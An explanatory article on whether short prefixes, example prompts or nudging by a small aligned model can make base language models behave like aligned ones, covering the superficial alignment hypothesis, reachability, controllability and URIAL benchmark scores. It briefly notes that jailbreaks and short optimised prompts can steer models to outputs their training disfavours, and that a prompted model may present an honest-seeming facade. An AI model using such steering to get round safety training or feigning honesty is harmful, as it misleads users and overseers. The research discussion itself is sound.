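# Nudging base language models with aligned-style prefixes, and what it shows about latent capabilities

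## What is a base model, and what does it mean to nudge one?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model, which is good at continuing a document but poor at holding a conversation. Developers then train the base model further on example answers and on judgements of answers. This second stage, called alignment tuning, produces an aligned model, the kind people use in chatbots.

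A base model often starts to behave like its aligned version when it is given a short opening to its answer, called a prefix. The model continues from the prefix with its weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged. Nudging a base model can loosely mean supplying such a prefix, but strictly the term names a technique in which a small aligned model inserts single words into the base model's answer. Researchers use results from both methods as evidence in a debate about how much alignment tuning adds to what a model learned in pre-training.

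### Predicting the next token

The model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) prints an answer about comic books token by token, in which "Superman" takes two tokens ("Super" and "man") and each digit of "1938" takes one. Given any stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks one token, either the most likely (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. This process treats words that an experimenter typed in the same way as words that the model generated, which is why a prefix can work.

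Pre-training rewards a model for continuing text as the training documents would, and questions in real documents aren't always followed by answers. According to Lin and colleagues, a base model may repeat a question, produce more questions, add background, or give an incoherent or unhelpful answer. For example, given "Who created the Superman cartoon character?", a base model might continue with "Who created Batman? Who created Spider-Man?" (an invented continuation), as if the line came from a quiz sheet. The actual answer from Meta's aligned model Llama-2-chat opens with "Thank you for asking!", names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, and then gives the comic book and year in which Superman first appeared.

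Alignment tuning usually has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to predict those answers. This is still next-token prediction, but on different text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training shifts the language model towards answers the reward model scores highly. Developers can reward correct answers directly when a computer can check them, as in mathematics.

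In writing on AI safety, "aligned" tends to mean that a system shares human values or pursues the goals its designers intended. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses the word mainly to mean following instructions, as a footnote explains. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses "adapted" instead to avoid this ambiguity. A base model that answers politely and declines dangerous requests after a prefix has become aligned only in the narrower sense used in *NUDGING*.

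The term "base" has also become a little less precise. Many developers now end a base model's training with mid-training, a late stage that uses selected data. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) note in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that the training data for two of the models they study, Olmo-3 and SmolLM3, include synthetic reasoning traces, which are machine-written solutions that work through a problem at length. A recent base model may therefore have been trained on plenty of assistant-like prose before any alignment tuning.

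### The opening and the rest

Write x for the question, c for the opening of the answer and y for the rest of it. The probability that the model produces this opening and then this continuation splits into two factors:

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) p(y | x, c)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any model and wherever the answer is split. The factor p(c | x) is the probability that the model produces the opening c unaided, and p(y | x, c) is the probability that it then continues with y. A prefix experiment fixes c, so its results depend only on the second factor.

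Suppose a base model opens its answer to a maths problem with "Okay" 5% of the time, and that it reaches the right answer in 80% of those attempts but only 30% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3, or 32.5%. If an experimenter types "Okay" at the start every time, the rate rises to 80%. Training that only made the model always open with "Okay" would produce the same rise, which could be mistaken for a large gain in skill. Training might also improve what comes after "Okay". Comparing the models before and after training with the same opening can begin to separate these cases, which comparing their final scores cannot do.

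Because the opening is fixed, a prefix experiment also doesn't measure the model's default behaviour, meaning what it does when nobody supplies a prefix. The 80% would be the same even if the model opened with "Okay" only once in a million attempts. Researchers also can't skip the experiment and count how good answers begin, because a model may open with "Okay" mostly on problems it would have solved anyway.

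### Three kinds of prefix

The longest prefixes are prompts with worked examples. Lin and colleagues built one called URIAL, which goes before the user's question. It starts with a short description of a helpful, honest and safe assistant, followed by three sample questions and answers. The questions are about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. They restyled the answers to greet the user, use numbered points where these fit, and end on a friendly or cautionary note. The answer about torture is a refusal with advice. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every question. In the notation above, it changes x, the text before the answer, and the model writes the opening of the answer itself.

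A fixed opening is far shorter, a few tokens at the start of the answer. Wang and colleagues call this prefilling and use openings of one or two tokens. In one example, they ask Olmo-3-7B, a base model, how many pupils a school has if 834 of them, two-thirds of the total, take music. When the answer starts with a full stop, a new line and the word "Answer", the model gives 1002, which is wrong, and stops after five tokens. When it starts with a full stop, a paragraph break and "Okay", the model works through the problem for 335 tokens and reaches 1251, which is right. The experimenter changes only the opening, and neither version mentions schools or fractions. One example is little evidence of how often this happens.

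In nudging, the supplied words arrive during the answer, and another model chooses them. Fei and colleagues pair a large base model with a small aligned one and proceed as follows:

1. The base model generates tokens until it reaches a position where its likeliest next token has a probability below a threshold, which they set at 0.4 for Llama-2 models and 0.3 for the other two families they tried.
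2. The small aligned model supplies one word at that position.
3. The base model carries on from the lengthened text until its top probability drops below the threshold again.
4. Each time the aligned model steps in, it also writes a short stretch ahead. If that stretch reaches the end of an answer, the program keeps all of it and stops.

In the paper's example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team, 26 get called back, and the model must work out how many did not make the cut. The base model, Llama-2-70b, immediately answers 21. With Llama-2-13b-chat nudging it, it opens with "Sure, I'd", later includes the words "So, let's", and reasons step by step to the correct answer, 17.

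Unlike a fixed opening, the nudging words depend on the question and on everything written so far, and they come from a model that has been through alignment tuning. A nudged answer therefore necessarily contains some of what alignment tuning produced, though how much is an open question.

A base model "without a prefix" also gets some help from its prompt. For their plain baseline, Lin and colleagues put the question in a template with one heading for the query and another for the answer. Wang and colleagues use prompts that ask for a step-by-step solution. Default behaviour in these papers therefore means behaviour under a template of this kind.

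### Two measures: entropy and KL divergence

Researchers need a number for how uncertain a model is about its next token, and another for how far two models differ. Entropy is the usual choice for uncertainty. If p(t) is the probability of token t, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. A model that gives one token all the probability has an entropy of zero. Two equally likely tokens make 1 bit and four make 2 bits.

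Real values fall in between. In the Superman answer, after the words "two American comic book", the Llama-2 base model gives "writers" 58%, "cre" (presumably the start of "creators") 16%, "artists" 13%, "authors" 6% and "fans" 5%. That is about 1.7 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to choosing among slightly more than three equally likely tokens. The aligned model gives "artists" 48% and "writers" 45%, or about 1.3 bits. Both bit values are approximate because Lin and colleagues print only the five most likely tokens for each model.

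KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two distributions over the same tokens. For an aligned model P and a base model Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) log₂ [P(t) / Q(t)]

and it is zero when the two are identical. At the same spot in the Superman answer, "artists" contributes 0.48 × log₂(0.48/0.13), about 0.9 bits, because the aligned model rates it so much higher than the base model does. The tokens that the aligned model rates lower take back roughly 0.3, and the divergence comes to about 0.6 bits. Swapping P and Q generally gives a different number, so Wang and colleagues compute it in both directions.

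Entropy and divergence can change independently. A base model may be nearly certain of its next token (low entropy) while the aligned model is nearly certain of a different one (large divergence), so a prefix that makes a base model more predictable does not necessarily bring it closer to the aligned model. Divergence also reflects differences in the text the two models are given. In the Superman example, only the aligned model received a long instruction to be helpful and safe before the question.

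Nudging gauges the base model's uncertainty by the probability of its most likely next token, a cruder measure than entropy. After "comic book", that token is "writers", with a probability of 58%. This is above the 40% threshold for Llama-2, so nudging would keep it.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Interest in prefixes grew out of an earlier claim about fine-tuning. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They drew 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing dataset. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of Bard, then Google's chatbot, in 58%. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of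 a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

From this, "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" argues for what it calls the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, alignment tuning picks the style in which the base model uses the knowledge and abilities it already has.

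The evidence is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. The thousand examples were few compared with a pre-training corpus, but they contained about 750,000 tokens of carefully chosen prose, and the selected version of the model had trained on them at least five times. LIMA was also weaker on safety. With 13 training examples of how to handle harmful requests, it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Lin and colleagues regarded LIMA as indirect support for the hypothesis and presented their own work, which leaves the weights unchanged, as direct support.

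The hypothesis also lacked a definition. Vergara-Browne and colleagues complain that nobody had fixed what "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats" meant, so that supporters pointed to small datasets, small weight changes or clever prompts as they pleased, while critics replied that many tasks keep improving with a great deal of further training. Their own version measures length. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

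C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it has access to θ

and restate the hypothesis as the claim that, for many tasks that are otherwise complex, this length is small once θ is a pre-trained model. They leave open how small counts as superficial, since they see no principled cut-off.

A prefix is a program in this sense. A two-token opening adds almost nothing to the program's length, and URIAL adds a page or two of text. Nudging adds the entire small aligned model, because any weights and data the program uses count towards its length. For a model with seven billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 14 gigabytes. This is an upper limit on what the aligned model contributes, since most of those gigabytes may not affect the words it inserts.

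Lin and colleagues take their results to show that "a proper prefix can trigger this acquired knowledge without tuning". The case is strong for facts. In another of their examples, where the key answer is "Chihuahua", they report that the base model can generate the answer after the opening "Thank you for asking! The", which gives no clue about which dog to name. It is harder to show that the model already had a particular way of responding. When a base model declines a request after a prompt that contains a written-out refusal, or works through a sum after an aligned model has inserted "So, let's", the prefix already contains part of the behaviour, and a sceptic can reply that the base model merely continued the pattern. Readers of these experiments disagree about whether the prefix reveals the behaviour or supplies it.

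## What is the difference between reachable and present?

A behaviour is reachable in a base model if some prefix leads the model to produce it. It is present if the model supplies it in the right cases when the prefix does not contain it. Nearly every behaviour is reachable in nearly every model, so a successful prefix is weak evidence of presence until we know what the prefix contributed. Presence is harder to establish than reachability, and it comes in degrees.

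### Why reachability is cheap

A language model computes a score z for each token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z(t)/T) / Σ exp(z(s)/T)

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which makes the probabilities more even as it rises. The exponential of a finite score is always positive, so every token has a nonzero probability at every step. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a base model gives a nonzero probability to any text that fits in its context window, including a correct proof, a polite refusal and a page of random letters.

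Even a model that has learned nothing can produce any given answer by chance. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) describe an imaginary program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and draws every token at random with equal probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing any given 20-token answer is about 1 in 10⁹⁴, which is tiny but above zero. Yet Harding and Sharadin hold that UNIFORM is able to do very little.

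In practice, decoding software prevents a model from generating some texts. Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 95%. Both give all other tokens a probability of zero. Greedy decoding allows only one text for each input. Whether a base model could have produced an answer unaided may therefore depend on the decoding settings. A prefix can bring back a text that these methods exclude, because the experimenter types the unlikely tokens, so the software doesn't have to choose them.

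The experimenter can also type most of the behaviour. Someone who wants a base model to write "I can't help with that request" can supply "I can't help with that" and let the model add "request". The refusal then comes from the experimenter, and the model only completes a common phrase. Even when the input does not spell out the output, a suitable input probably exists. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that for common architectures, including GPT-style transformers, any specified output almost always has some input that produces it. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes that the limited capacity of a model's output layer can leave some tokens that the model never predicts, though it describes this as unlikely in practice.

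### Reachable sets and controllability

Researchers have borrowed stricter definitions from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) starts with a text x₀ that the experimenter cannot change. An output y belongs to the reachable set Rᵏ(x₀) if some prompt of at most k tokens makes the model produce y after x₀. The paper excludes the trivial case in which the prompt overrides the model and supplies y itself. It also uses greedy decoding, so y must become the model's top choice, a much stricter requirement than having nonzero probability.

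For a dataset of pairs (x₀, y), they call a model k-ε controllable if

Pr[y ∉ Rᵏ(x₀)] ≤ ε

In words, prompts of up to k tokens fail to reach at most a fraction ε of the targets.

They tested three base models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, on Wikipedia passages from the Wikitext dataset. For each passage, a search program tried prompts of one token, then longer ones up to ten, to find one that would make a chosen target token the most likely to come next when placed before the passage. When the target was the actual next token in the article, the search succeeded over 97% of the time in all three models. When it was one of the 75 tokens the model had originally given the highest probability, the rate was at least 85%. For targets sampled evenly from the most likely token to the least likely, the rate was only 46.43% in Falcon-7b. Still, prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes made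 one of the least likely tokens the most likely. Among the targets the search reached, the prompt length required had little to do with how likely the token had been beforehand.

These rates are lower bounds, since a search can miss a prompt that exists. They also concern single tokens, and a behaviour such as reasoning through a problem takes hundreds. More importantly for the debate about prefixes, the search program was given each target token and looked for a separate prompt to produce it. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, or 2¹⁶, so ten tokens can form 2¹⁶⁰ prompts. That is more than enough for the prompt itself to encode which of the 2¹⁶ possible tokens to output.

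Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit for self-attention, the component through which a transformer's tokens exchange information. If the fixed text pushes a layer's output too far from the target, no prompt of k tokens can correct it, and the distance that a prompt can correct grows in proportion to k. The theorem covers one attention layer, not a whole model, but it illustrates why a claim of reachability needs a limit on prompt length, because the influence of the original text shrinks when the prompt is long enough.

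In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) call a sentence θ-reachable if the model generates it with a probability of at least θ. They consider only "meaningful" sentences, those that one could assemble from pieces of text on the internet. They define a model as controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text leads the model to produce it almost certainly within a finite number of steps.

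They argue that well-trained models are controllable in this sense. The argument depends on postulates about what a well-trained model is, including one that the model can map meaningful inputs onto every meaningful output, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) object in *GenCtrl* that theories of this kind often rely on impractical assumptions. They require instead that a user can steer the model to every value in a target range (of formality, say) from every starting text. In their experiments, language and image models seldom met this standard even on simple tasks, and the results varied greatly with the setting. The two findings are compatible, because a prompt may exist for each sentence a user could want even if no method reliably produces a given kind of answer from every starting conversation.

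But if Soatto and colleagues are right, some starting text makes a base model refuse a dangerous request, and another makes it comply. If reachability were enough to show that a behaviour was "already there", both behaviours would have been there, along with every other behaviour that a meaningful sentence can express. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, make aligned models produce harmful text, so harmful conduct would be present in aligned models in the same sense as good conduct is in base models. The claim that alignment tuning merely uncovered a behaviour therefore needs evidence that the behaviour was easier to reach than its opposite, or that the prefix supplied little of it.

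### Working criteria for presence

Some recent definitions of capability require more than one success. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when a model's average score across various questions and prompts is well above a baseline and remains so after small changes in wording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise treats capability as a regularity across groups of similar test conditions, and notes that a single failure may have an accidental cause. Neither definition accounts for how much of the behaviour the prompt supplied, which is the main concern with prefixes.

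Five questions help to fill the gap. They are working criteria, and researchers have no agreed standard or rule for weighing one against another.

The length of a prefix is a crude guide to how much information it carries about the behaviour, which is what matters. A short prefix has less room for the behaviour, but "I can't" is only two words and is already most of a refusal. Researchers can measure the information more directly.

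It also matters whether the prefix is the same for all inputs. If an experimenter fixes the prefix before seeing the questions, it cannot contain the answer to any particular one. Starting the answers to a thousand maths problems with "Okay", for example, reveals none of the numbers. The prompts that the Wikitext search found differ from target to target, and nudging words differ from answer to answer, so in both cases the choice of words can convey part of the answer. A fixed prefix can still supply whatever all the answers have in common, such as a tone, a format or a decision to refuse.

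A test should check that the behaviour appears in the right cases and not in others. If every answer is made to open with "I'm sorry, but" and the model refuses requests for both bomb instructions and a bread recipe, the refusals come from the prefix. A fairer test uses a neutral opening for both dangerous and harmless requests. A 90% refusal rate on dangerous requests would be good evidence that the model distinguishes between them if the rate on harmless ones were 5%, but almost no evidence if it were 88%.

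It also matters whether the behaviour lasts after the prefix ends. A model that follows a polite greeting with a list of unrelated quiz questions has shown very little politeness. A model that stays polite for 300 tokens has shown more, but each token it writes becomes part of the text it continues, so after two courteous sentences it has a longer courteous passage to extend. Persistence is therefore stronger evidence when each step requires something new, as in a calculation, than when the model can repeat a pattern.

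Finally, the behaviour should survive rewording of both the question and the prefix. If "Okay" works and "Alright" does not, the effect may depend on a quirk of the training data. But failing this test does not prove that the ability is missing. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a man who can tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries. He may get them wrong in a badly lit room without having lost the ability.

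By these criteria, the opening that led to "Chihuahua" is good evidence of a stored fact because it is short and would suit many questions. URIAL is the same for all inputs, but it is long and includes a complete refusal, so it is much weaker evidence that the base model had already learned when to refuse.

### Presence and default behaviour

A behaviour can be present without being the default, as when a base model reasons well after "Okay" but rarely starts its response that way. Conversely, a model that answered "I can't help with that" to every message would refuse by default without being able to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

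*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) draws a similar distinction for models that handle images and text. It breaks a task into steps, some of which depend on the results of earlier ones, and scores each step under three conditions. "Natural capability" is the model's success rate without help. "Intrinsic capability" is its success rate when it is given correct results for the earlier steps, and "resilience capability" is its success rate when it is given false ones. A model with high intrinsic and low natural capability on a step can do that step, but usually fails because it gets the earlier ones wrong.

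The parallel with prefixes is loose, since a correct intermediate result contains information about the problem and "Okay" does not. Still, the condition with false results suggests a useful control for prefix experiments, in which the model is given an irrelevant or misleading opening of the same length. If the model does equally well, the words of the original prefix did not matter.

Which of the two to measure depends on the question. Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know its default behaviour, because users will not type the special opening. But working out what alignment tuning taught the model requires knowing what was present before tuning.

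### Eliciting a capability or creating one

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) apply this second question to post-training, which covers alignment tuning and any other training after the base model. They say training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours more frequent that the base model could already produce in practice, and creates one if it extends the range of what the model can produce. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either, so they object to the common view that the first imitates while the second discovers.

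The words "in practice" are needed because every text has some probability under a softmax. Li and Liu therefore replace the set of possible texts with what they call accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can produce within finite budgets for sampling, decoding, search, optimisation and divergence from the base model. They picture it as a landscape:

- Behaviours in a basin appear under ordinary sampling.
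- Behaviours in a tail are rare, but turn up if one draws many samples.
- Behaviours behind a barrier need a run of unlikely or unstable intermediate steps. A solution with 100 steps, each of which goes right 90% of the time, succeeds in about 1 attempt in 40,000.
- Unsupported behaviours have no probability at all under the base model.

Making basin or tail behaviours more frequent is elicitation. Getting past a barrier requires changing how the model produces its answers, such as by adding search, tools or feedback on intermediate steps, and Li and Liu place this closer to creation than to elicitation. Unsupported behaviours require new information or a different learning process.

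They suggest that many forms of instruction following, formatting and style lie in basins, which is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. They offer no experiment to support this suggestion, and it fits poorly with the unhelpful continuations that Lin and colleagues report. Helpful answers look more like a tail than a basin when a base model has no template or prefix.

The mathematics shows how gradual the change from tail to unsupported is. Reinforcement learning on language models usually rewards good answers while penalising KL divergence from the base model p₀. The best distribution under this arrangement is

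q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Training thus multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward. A rare good answer a overtakes a common bad answer b when

R(x, a) − R(x, b) > β ln[p₀(b | x) / p₀(a | x)]

If a starts at 1% and b at 99%, the reward gap has to exceed 4.6β. If a starts at one in a million and b takes nearly all the rest, the gap has to exceed 13.8β. Making the good answer 10,000 times rarer therefore only triples the required gap. The formula breaks down only when p₀(a | x) is exactly zero, which a softmax never gives, so the theory's only cutoff excludes no real behaviour.

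In practice the limit comes earlier, because training can reward only the answers it samples. If a behaviour occurs once in a million attempts, a run with 10,000 samples has a 99% chance of missing it, while a run with ten million will almost certainly find it. The same behaviour in the same base model would therefore count as inaccessible with the smaller budget and accessible with the larger one. Li and Liu accept this, and describe accessible support as a diagnostic concept that has no unique way to be estimated and depends on the base model, the decoding method, the evaluation signal and the computing budget.

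Setting thresholds on the chance of success does not remove the difficulty of telling reachable behaviours from present ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls a problem practically impossible for a model if the chance of success is below a tiny bound ε, and feasible if the chance is above a bound δ that rules out lucky guesses. It concentrates on these two groups and sets aside the problems in between. But δ can be any number up to 1, and the disputed behaviours often fall between the two bounds.

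Prefixes make the budget harder to define. Typing one unlikely word can avoid the need for a million samples, but only if someone knows which word to type, and it is unclear whether that knowledge should count towards the budget. Nudging is even harder to classify because a second model intervenes throughout the answer. This changes how the answer is produced, which resembles Li and Liu's description of crossing a barrier, even though the base model's weights stay the same. Their distinction is most useful for getting researchers to make their claims more specific. A higher score after training does not show that training created a capability, and the best evidence that it did not is a base model that produces the same behaviour when researchers draw more samples.

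### Having a capability

Harding and Sharadin draw on the philosophy of ability. They think most researchers use a simple account in which a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions, including a prompt, under which it does the task reliably. This is roughly reachability with the added requirement that the model succeed reliably.

Their counterexample is a prompt that tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, and would do so every time, but it is following the instruction rather than adding 23 and 34.

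To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin add a condition. A model has an ability if, in some set of background conditions and across a range of questions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as being directed at the task. They call this "trying", in a thin sense that requires no intention or awareness. Their behavioural test for trying is that the output should change when a relevant part of the input changes, and stay the same when an irrelevant part does. If "What is 23 + 34?" is changed to "What is 24 + 34?", a model that is adding will answer 58, while one that is repeating will still answer 57. If the original question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", a model that is adding will still answer 57.

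An evaluator following this account asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test for trying, and checks whether the rest are reliably correct under at least one set. The same procedure would work for refusals. Changing "How do I kill a process on my computer?" to "How do I kill my neighbour?" should turn an answer into a refusal, and rephrasing either question should not change whether the model refuses.

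This account partly supports the view that prefixes reveal what a base model can do. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the function that its weights compute, and treat prompts and sampling methods as background conditions. A fixed prefix that brings out good arithmetic would then reveal an ability of the base model. But they think a complex arrangement that chains several model calls together should be treated as a new model. By that reasoning, a base model nudged by an aligned model is arguably a new system, whose abilities need not belong to the base model alone.

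Proponents of this account acknowledge its limits. If the evaluator discards most outputs, the verdict depends on the few that remain. Behavioural tests also cannot distinguish between two explanations that predict the same outputs in every condition. In that case, researchers have to look for evidence in the model's activations and weights.

### Imitating an aligned speaker

A sceptic can accept that a base model is able to answer like an aligned assistant but deny that it is disposed to. Pre-training teaches a model to continue documents by all kinds of writers, so it will continue a swindler's letter as readily as a careful assistant's reply. On this view, the careful reply shows only that the model can write like a careful assistant, just as an actor's convincing performance as a doctor doesn't show how he behaves offstage.

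Harding and Sharadin accommodate this objection by separating a model's ability to do something from its propensity to try. In their view, reinforcement learning from human feedback leaves most abilities intact but changes how often the model tries to use them. An aligned model writes hate speech in far fewer settings than before, but they think it keeps the ability, since jailbreaks and a little further fine-tuning bring the behavior back. The same reasoning suggests that a prefix can show a base model's ability to behave like an assistant, while the propensity to do so comes from alignment tuning.

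The objection is stronger for conduct than for skill. A model can imitate a reliable calculator only by giving the right answers, and if it does so for every sum one might ask, calling this imitation hardly counts against its ability to do arithmetic. Harding and Sharadin similarly accept that a man whose rule of thumb gave the right verdict on every vase would be able to detect forgeries. Honesty and caution are different because they depend on what a model does when the prompt doesn't call for them or encourages the opposite. Correct arithmetic after a neutral prefix is therefore better evidence about a base model than virtuous text after a virtuous prefix.

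One could reply that an aligned model also predicts tokens, and may also be imitating a character, one that training has made the default. If so, a disposition is behaviour that persists across many situations, and a base model with a prefix differs from an aligned model in how stable its behaviour is. Researchers could measure that difference by counting how often the behaviour appears without a prefix and testing how strong a contrary prompt must be to stop it.

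The hardest case Harding and Sharadin raise for their own account suggests that ability and propensity are not fully separate. They imagine a model tuned so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to try to write hate speech. Most people would say the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. One remedy they consider is to require that the action be practically available to the model, measured by the probability of the outputs that would count as performing it. This probability depends on the prompt, so good conduct may be available to a base model with the prefix and unavailable without it.

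## Does a nudged base model answer as well as an aligned one?

Base models from 2023 and 2024 scored nearly as well as their aligned versions on everyday questions when given a suitable prompt or nudged by a small aligned model, and some scored higher. On tests with right and wrong answers, the gap depends on the task, the size of the base model and how the developer trained the aligned version.

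### A prompt of helpful conversations

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attempt by the AI company Anthropic to turn base models into assistants with a prompt alone. The prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, placed before the user's first message. The assistant was polite, helpful and accurate in every conversation, but none showed it refusing a dangerous request. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations before the team had any tests to tune them to.

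The team tried the prompt on models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. For the main test they wrote about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse response, and checked which response the model favoured. They scored a response a to a question q by

I(a, q) = log [P(a | q) / P(a)]

which measures how much more likely the question makes the response. Dividing by P(a) helps when the two responses differ greatly in length, since a long text always has a low probability.

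With the prompt, the models favoured the better response more often, and larger models improved more. This held even for the questions about harm, although the prompt contained no examples of the assistant resisting a harmful request. Askell and colleagues attributed this to larger models being better at picking up a prompt's framing. The prompt also made the models' continuations of toxic text less toxic, again with the largest effect in the largest models. Small models wrote worse Python code with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code.

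Paid workers then made about 6,000 comparisons between pairs of models. They preferred models with the full prompt to models with a single example conversation. The team left out models with no prompt because these would rarely have kept to a dialogue format. The tests also did not include a model trained on human preferences, so they show that the full prompt helps but not how close it comes to alignment tuning.

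Askell and colleagues also trained the prompt's effect into the weights, a method they call context distillation. They fine-tuned a model p_θ to minimise

L(θ) = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

where p₀ is the original model, C is the prompt and X is ordinary text. The new model learns to predict text without the prompt as the old one did with it. Fine-tuning on the prompt itself has a different effect. A model that has just read the numbers 1 to 63 expects 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on that list does not expect 64 out of the blue, though it picks up the pattern once someone starts counting. Workers preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time. Training can thus change a model's weights without adding much that a prompt could not, so a change in weights is not in itself evidence of a new capability.

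The team did not expect prompts to be enough. A prompted model might put up "an honest-seeming facade", for example by implying that it can book a flight, because assistants in its training data talk that way. They also suspected that a prompt could only make a model imitate a blend of its training data, without exceeding the performance found there.

### Where base and aligned models choose different tokens

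By 2023, developers had released open models in pairs, a base version and an aligned one. Lin and colleagues used three such pairs to find out which words alignment tuning changes. They let the aligned model answer a question with greedy decoding. Then, at each position in that answer, they gave the base model the question and everything the aligned model had written so far, and ranked all possible next tokens by the probability the base model gave them. The place in this ranking of the token that the aligned model chose is called the base rank, and it sorts positions into three classes:

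- At an unshifted position the base rank is 1, so both models have the same top choice.
- At a marginal position the base rank is 2 or 3, so the base model could easily produce the token under sampling.
- At a shifted position the token comes fourth or lower, and the base model is unlikely to produce it.

Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. Lin and colleagues give the shifted share for the three model pairs as 5–7% in one place and 5–8% in their conclusion. The pairs were Llama-2 with Llama-2-chat, Llama-2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. Of the aligned models, only Llama-2-chat had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, yet similar words shifted in all three pairs, including "However", "Here", "To" and "cannot". Words that carried the facts of an answer were mostly at unshifted positions.

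The two models' predictions also became more similar as the answer went on. The KL divergence between them fell, and the probability the base model gave to the aligned model's token rose to nearly 1 by the end. Soon after the fifth token, the average base rank was below 5. Lin and colleagues conclude from this that alignment tuning matters most for the opening words, and that the base model has already learned enough to follow instructions.

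These figures measure how well the base model agrees with the aligned model on text the aligned model wrote. At every position the base model is continuing a good assistant's answer that it would seldom have written itself. The two models disagree about the top token at 22.3% of positions. If the disagreements were spread evenly, a base model that always took its own top choice would first differ from the aligned model's answer at the fourth or fifth token on average. Since disagreements are most common near the start, it would usually differ sooner. After that it is writing a different text, and base ranks don't measure how good that text is.

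One simple explanation for the fading is that, by the 200th token, the base model's context contains 199 tokens of polite, well-organised prose, often with numbered points, and it can continue the pattern. The aligned model's text is also unusually easy to predict because greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. We would therefore expect some convergence even if alignment tuning had taught the model a lot.

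The share of shifted tokens also doesn't measure their importance. Changing "can" to "cannot" alters a single token but reverses the meaning of an answer. Some differences this important fall in the marginal class. For example, a base model that ranks the correct digit second still gets the sum wrong under greedy decoding.

### URIAL's scores

Letting the base model write its own answers tests the hypothesis better. Lin and colleagues did this with URIAL, their prompt of a short description and three restyled examples. They assembled 1,000 instructions from existing collections. GPT-4 graded the answers to the 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded the answers to the 200 harmful ones for safety. The average below covers all six scores. "Template only" means that the base model received the question under a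 plain heading.

| Model | Helpfulness | Factual accuracy | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, template only | 3.05 | 3.14 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7b with URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat (aligned) | 4.10 | 4.26 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b with URIAL | 4.57 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct (aligned) | 4.36 | 4.29 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b, template only | 3.70 | 3.78 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
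| Llama-2-70b with URIAL | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat (aligned) | 4.50 | 4.54 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

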